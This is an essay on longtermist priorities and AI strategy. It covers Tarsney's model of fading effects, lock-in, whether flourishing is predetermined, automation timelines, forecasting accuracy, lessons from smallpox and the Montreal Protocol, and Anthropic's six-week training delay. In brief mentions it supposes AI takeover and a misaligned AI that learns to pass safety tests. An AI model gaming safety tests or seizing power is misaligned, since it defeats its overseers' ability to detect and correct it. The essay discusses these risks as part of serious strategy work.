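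Greaves also points out that people face the same difficulty when they choose a career or decide whether to have children, and most manage to choose. Complex cluelessness is a good reason to investigate a project's likely side effects, but a weak reason to do nothing.

### Effects that fade

Even an effect that is clearly good may not last. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), by Christian Tarsney, examines whether this possibility defeats longtermism, the view that what we should do depends mainly on effects in the very distant future.

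Tarsney compares spending $1 million on public health programmes in the developing world with spending it on research on preventing pandemics. According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary, the health programmes would produce 10,000 extra years of healthy life on average. The research would slightly reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe.

The research stops making a difference if a later event makes the world the same as it would have been without the research. Tarsney calls this kind of event an exogenous nullifying event. For example, a different catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the research saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might eventually have built a civilisation just as good. To find the value of the research, Tarsney multiplies the difference it makes in each future year by the chance that no nullifying event has happened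 yet, then adds up the results.

If the difference is worth the same amount *v* every year and has a fixed chance *r* of ending each year, its expected total value is *v* ÷ *r*. The table assumes, for illustration, that civilisation produces 10 billion years of healthy life annually.

| Yearly chance that the effect ends | Chance it remains after 100 years | Chance it remains after 1,000 years | Average duration | Cut in catastrophe risk needed to match the health programmes |
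|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 100 years | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 1,000 years | 1 in 1 billion |
| 0.0001% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 1 million years | 1 in 1 trillion |

Growth makes the result even more sensitive to *r*. If a civilisation spreads through space in all directions at a steady speed, the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time. The total value is then proportional to 1 ÷ *r*⁴, so an effect that is ten times less likely to end each year is worth 10,000 times as much.

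In a talk about the paper, Tarsney says that longtermism mostly survives the test, but that its advantage may come largely from tiny probabilities of astronomically large benefits. For example, suppose someone is 99% sure that effects have a 1% chance of ending each year, and gives a 1% probability to the table's bottom row, where they last 1,000,000 years on average. The average duration is then 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,099 years, and about 99% of it comes from the possibility she thinks is very unlikely. Someone unwilling to rely entirely on such possibilities can reasonably give more weight to the next century or two.

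### What lock-in would change

Many advocates of work on AI reply that the chance of an effect ending in any given year could soon drop sharply. If AI makes some arrangements practically permanent, an effect only has to last until that happens.

Suppose an AI company adds a clause about the welfare of digital minds to its rules for its models' behavior, and each year there is a 20% chance somebody removes it. If AI makes the rules permanent in five years, the clause has about a 33% chance of surviving until then. If that happens in twenty years, the chance is about 1%. If the rules never became permanent, the clause would last five years on average and have almost no effect on the distant future.

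This reply is sound but incomplete, because the event that causes lock-in may also undo earlier work. *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely*, a forum post, gives the example of someone who improves current policies but thinks they will probably lead to extinction. If humanity survives anyway, something probably disrupted those policies, and her improvements may have been lost too. Similarly, a government that takes over the AI company in an emergency might write its own rules.

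Lock-in also preserves mistakes. If the clause gives votes to systems that turn out to have no feelings, its author will regret that it lasted. People who expect lock-in therefore have more reason to worry about complex cluelessness, because they may not be able to correct a bad choice later.

### Whether the outcome is already settled

A different worry is that the future may already be almost certain to go well, or almost certain to go badly, without our knowing which. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), by Fin Moorhouse and Carlo Leonardo Attubato, compares two campaigns for a city council bill. In one, the council members are undecided, and the bill has an even chance. In the other, most members will follow the mayor, who has already made up her mind. The campaigners don't know which way she decided, so they still put the odds at even, but lobbying a few members is much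 less likely to change the result.

Moorhouse and Attubato assume that a given amount of effort multiplies the odds of success by the same factor wherever they start. An effort that raises the odds by 10% moves a 50% chance to 52.4%, but a 1% chance to only 1.1%. For small efforts, the gain is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the true chance of success. If we don't know *p*, the expected gain is proportional to:

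*m*(1 − *m*) − Var(*p*)

Here *m* is the average of our estimates of *p*, and Var(*p*) is their variance, a measure of their spread. Uncertainty about *p* therefore reduces the expected gain. If we are sure that *p* is 10%, the formula gives 0.09. If we think *p* has a 90% chance of being 1% and a 10% chance of being 91%, the average is still 10%, but the formula gives only 0.017.

They apply this to flourishing, which they define as a mostly great future if humanity survives. Their best guess is that the true chance of flourishing is probably close to zero, but they give about a 10% probability that it is between 10% and 95%, and a small probability that flourishing is nearly guaranteed. This cuts the expected gain from work on flourishing by about 60%. They would be more pessimistic if our civilisation seemed set on one course, but it isn't obviously heading for a narrow world government,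 and it isn't especially cautious and cooperative either.

The reduction is smaller for work on survival, because there is more evidence about survival. Nuclear near misses, for example, suggest that it was never guaranteed. Work on survival therefore looks about twice as promising relative to work on flourishing as it did before the reduction.

That matters less than it may seem. If survival has an 80% chance and flourishing has a 10% chance, as in MacAskill's model, the same small shift in the odds does (1 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 4.5 times as much good for flourishing as for survival. Halving this ratio still leaves flourishing about twice as valuable to work on. Moorhouse and Attubato think a factor of two is "small change" when people are this uncertain. Their comparison also assumes that a unit of effort shifts both sets of odds equally, and much of the disagreement is about whether it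 does.

Amodei writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, and he thinks the right choices can make those risks "very small". Zvi quotes this passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but doubts that running a company carefully is enough. If Zvi is right, excellent work inside one company may still do little to change the outcome.

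### When AI research becomes automated

How much people can change the long-term future also depends on when AI automates AI research. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor compare full automation by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. To estimate the value of preventing an AI takeover, they multiply the reduction in risk by the value of the future without a takeover.

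They estimate that this value is highest with the 2035 date. It is 30–50% higher than with 2027, mainly because a faster transition would make it easier for a few people to seize power. It is 55–90% higher than with 2045, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments such as China's to have more influence by then. So cutting the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case might do as much good as cutting it by 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

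MacAskill and Taylor think researchers and policymakers who can start at once should focus on early dates, because they may well be able to act in time. They think funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, because finding good uses for large amounts of money takes time. People trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover should tentatively plan for 2045, when a takeover is less likely to make their work irrelevant.

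These estimates are fragile. On a scale where 1 is the best case, Taylor puts the value of the future with the 2035 date at 0.27, and MacAskill puts it at 0.068. They say they might easily have ranked 2027 first if they had made the estimates on a different day.

They also deliberately leave out how likely each date is. If 2027 is twice as likely as 2035, someone who could reduce the risk equally in both cases should plan for 2027, even though success in 2035 would be worth 1.5 times as much. A commenter on the forum post *Broad timelines* thinks most people should focus on early dates, but is very uncertain whether work on flourishing should be an exception.

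### The record of foresight

Recent forecasts give some reason to take early dates seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

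AI has progressed in mathematics faster than nearly everyone expected. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

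Forecasters have done better on other questions. Most expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now, and Todd says they were right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. For instance, forecasters predicted 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. An older survey asked 352 experts about 32 milestones, and six years later Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their predictions about right on the whole. So we can't correct every forecast by assuming that AI will arrive sooner.

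People also give ranges that are too narrow. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked readers for ranges they were 90% sure contained the answer. On one question about a programming contest, the ranges overlapped so little that at most half could be right.

Few forecasts cover decades. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues scored predictions from 1988 and 1997 over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Even 25 years is far shorter than the periods in Tarsney's model.

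Detailed scenarios may still be useful despite this record. Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, since events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the story. But *AI 2027* could base the pace of AI on existing trends, while it had to invent political events such as the committee's 6–4 vote. Planners should therefore trust such a scenario more on the speed of technology than on what governments will do. They should also tie their plans to events instead of dates, for example by deciding what to do once AI can carry out half of a company's research.

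Policymakers can take small steps without a forecast for 2045, but they need to see the results before conditions change. A legislator could choose steps that show results within months, or write the next step into the law so that it takes effect automatically if AI reaches a certain level of capability.

### Smallpox and the ozone layer

Some limited projects have nevertheless had lasting effects across the world. Smallpox was still killing around two million people a year when the campaign to eradicate it intensified in 1967. Health workers could recognise the disease by its rash and count the remaining cases. They had a vaccine that survived tropical heat and a cheap two-pronged needle that almost anyone could learn to use. The virus infected only humans, so it could not return from animals once it stopped spreading among people.

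The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica in 1985.

The Montreal Protocol originally required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. As the evidence grew and companies developed substitutes, governments tightened the treaty to require rich countries to stop producing CFCs by 1996. A fund helped poorer countries to switch, and members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Countries have now eliminated about 99% of the chemicals the treaty originally targeted. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of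 the world by around 2040, and over Antarctica by around 2066.

The people running the treaty also corrected mistakes. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one CFC, and others soon traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the authorities there acted. Some substitutes for CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those too.

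Both projects had a measurable target, feedback on progress, and a workable tool or substitute. Some AI problems have these advantages and others don't.

| Problem | Measurable target | Feedback | Tool or substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | No cases | New cases appeared within weeks | Vaccine |
| Ozone loss | Amount of CFCs produced | Scientists measure CFCs in the air | Other chemicals |
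| Memory errors in software | Lines of code translated | Engineers test each translation | Rust, and AI that translates code into it |
| A treaty limiting AI chips | Share of chips found | Inspectors could miss a secret project | Monitoring devices still need development |
| Aligning superintelligence | No agreed test | Failure may come too late to correct | No method known to be reliable |
| AI-enabled seizure of power | No agreed measure | The winners could hide the evidence | Laws that the winners could change |

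The lack of a substitute is a particular problem for anyone who wants companies to give up superintelligence. A chemical company that stopped making CFCs could sell other refrigerants. An AI company could sell safer, more limited systems, but investors who expect superintelligence to transform the economy are unlikely to value these as highly.

Even all three advantages don't guarantee success. When the World Health Organization launched a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955, it had a clear target, case counts, and cheap insecticides and drugs. It gave up on worldwide eradication in 1969, partly because mosquitoes had evolved resistance. A misaligned AI that learned to pass safety tests would pose a similar problem.

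It is also unclear how long a successful project continues to make a difference. Without the 1967 campaign, someone else might have eradicated smallpox by 2000. In that case, the campaign saved roughly 40 million lives, assuming deaths would otherwise have continued at two million a year, but made much less difference after 2000. Saving that many lives was an enormous achievement, and worth the effort even if it did little to change the long-term future.

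### A six-week delay

A recent decision by Anthropic illustrates how little a visible action may change, even in the near future. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that on November 30, 2026, the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

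Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The pause affects the first stage of training, while the company's other research continues. At 2.5 days each, Anthropic would need about 146 such pauses to postpone these capabilities by a year.

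A shorter wait can achieve more if the company repeats it. Anthropic also plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that following this rule throughout the transition would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the delays would be about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively.

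Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both are much shorter than the extra year or two Amodei had hoped to gain by slowing down.

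These figures are estimates of when capabilities arrive, so they don't measure everything the six-week pause could achieve. If Anthropic uses the time to prevent the theft of a dangerous model, that could matter much more than three days. Other companies might copy the pause, or use it to catch up. Anthropic could help outsiders judge whether the pause was worthwhile by publishing in January which security and alignment problems it had fixed, and which fixes would otherwise have come too late for the new model.
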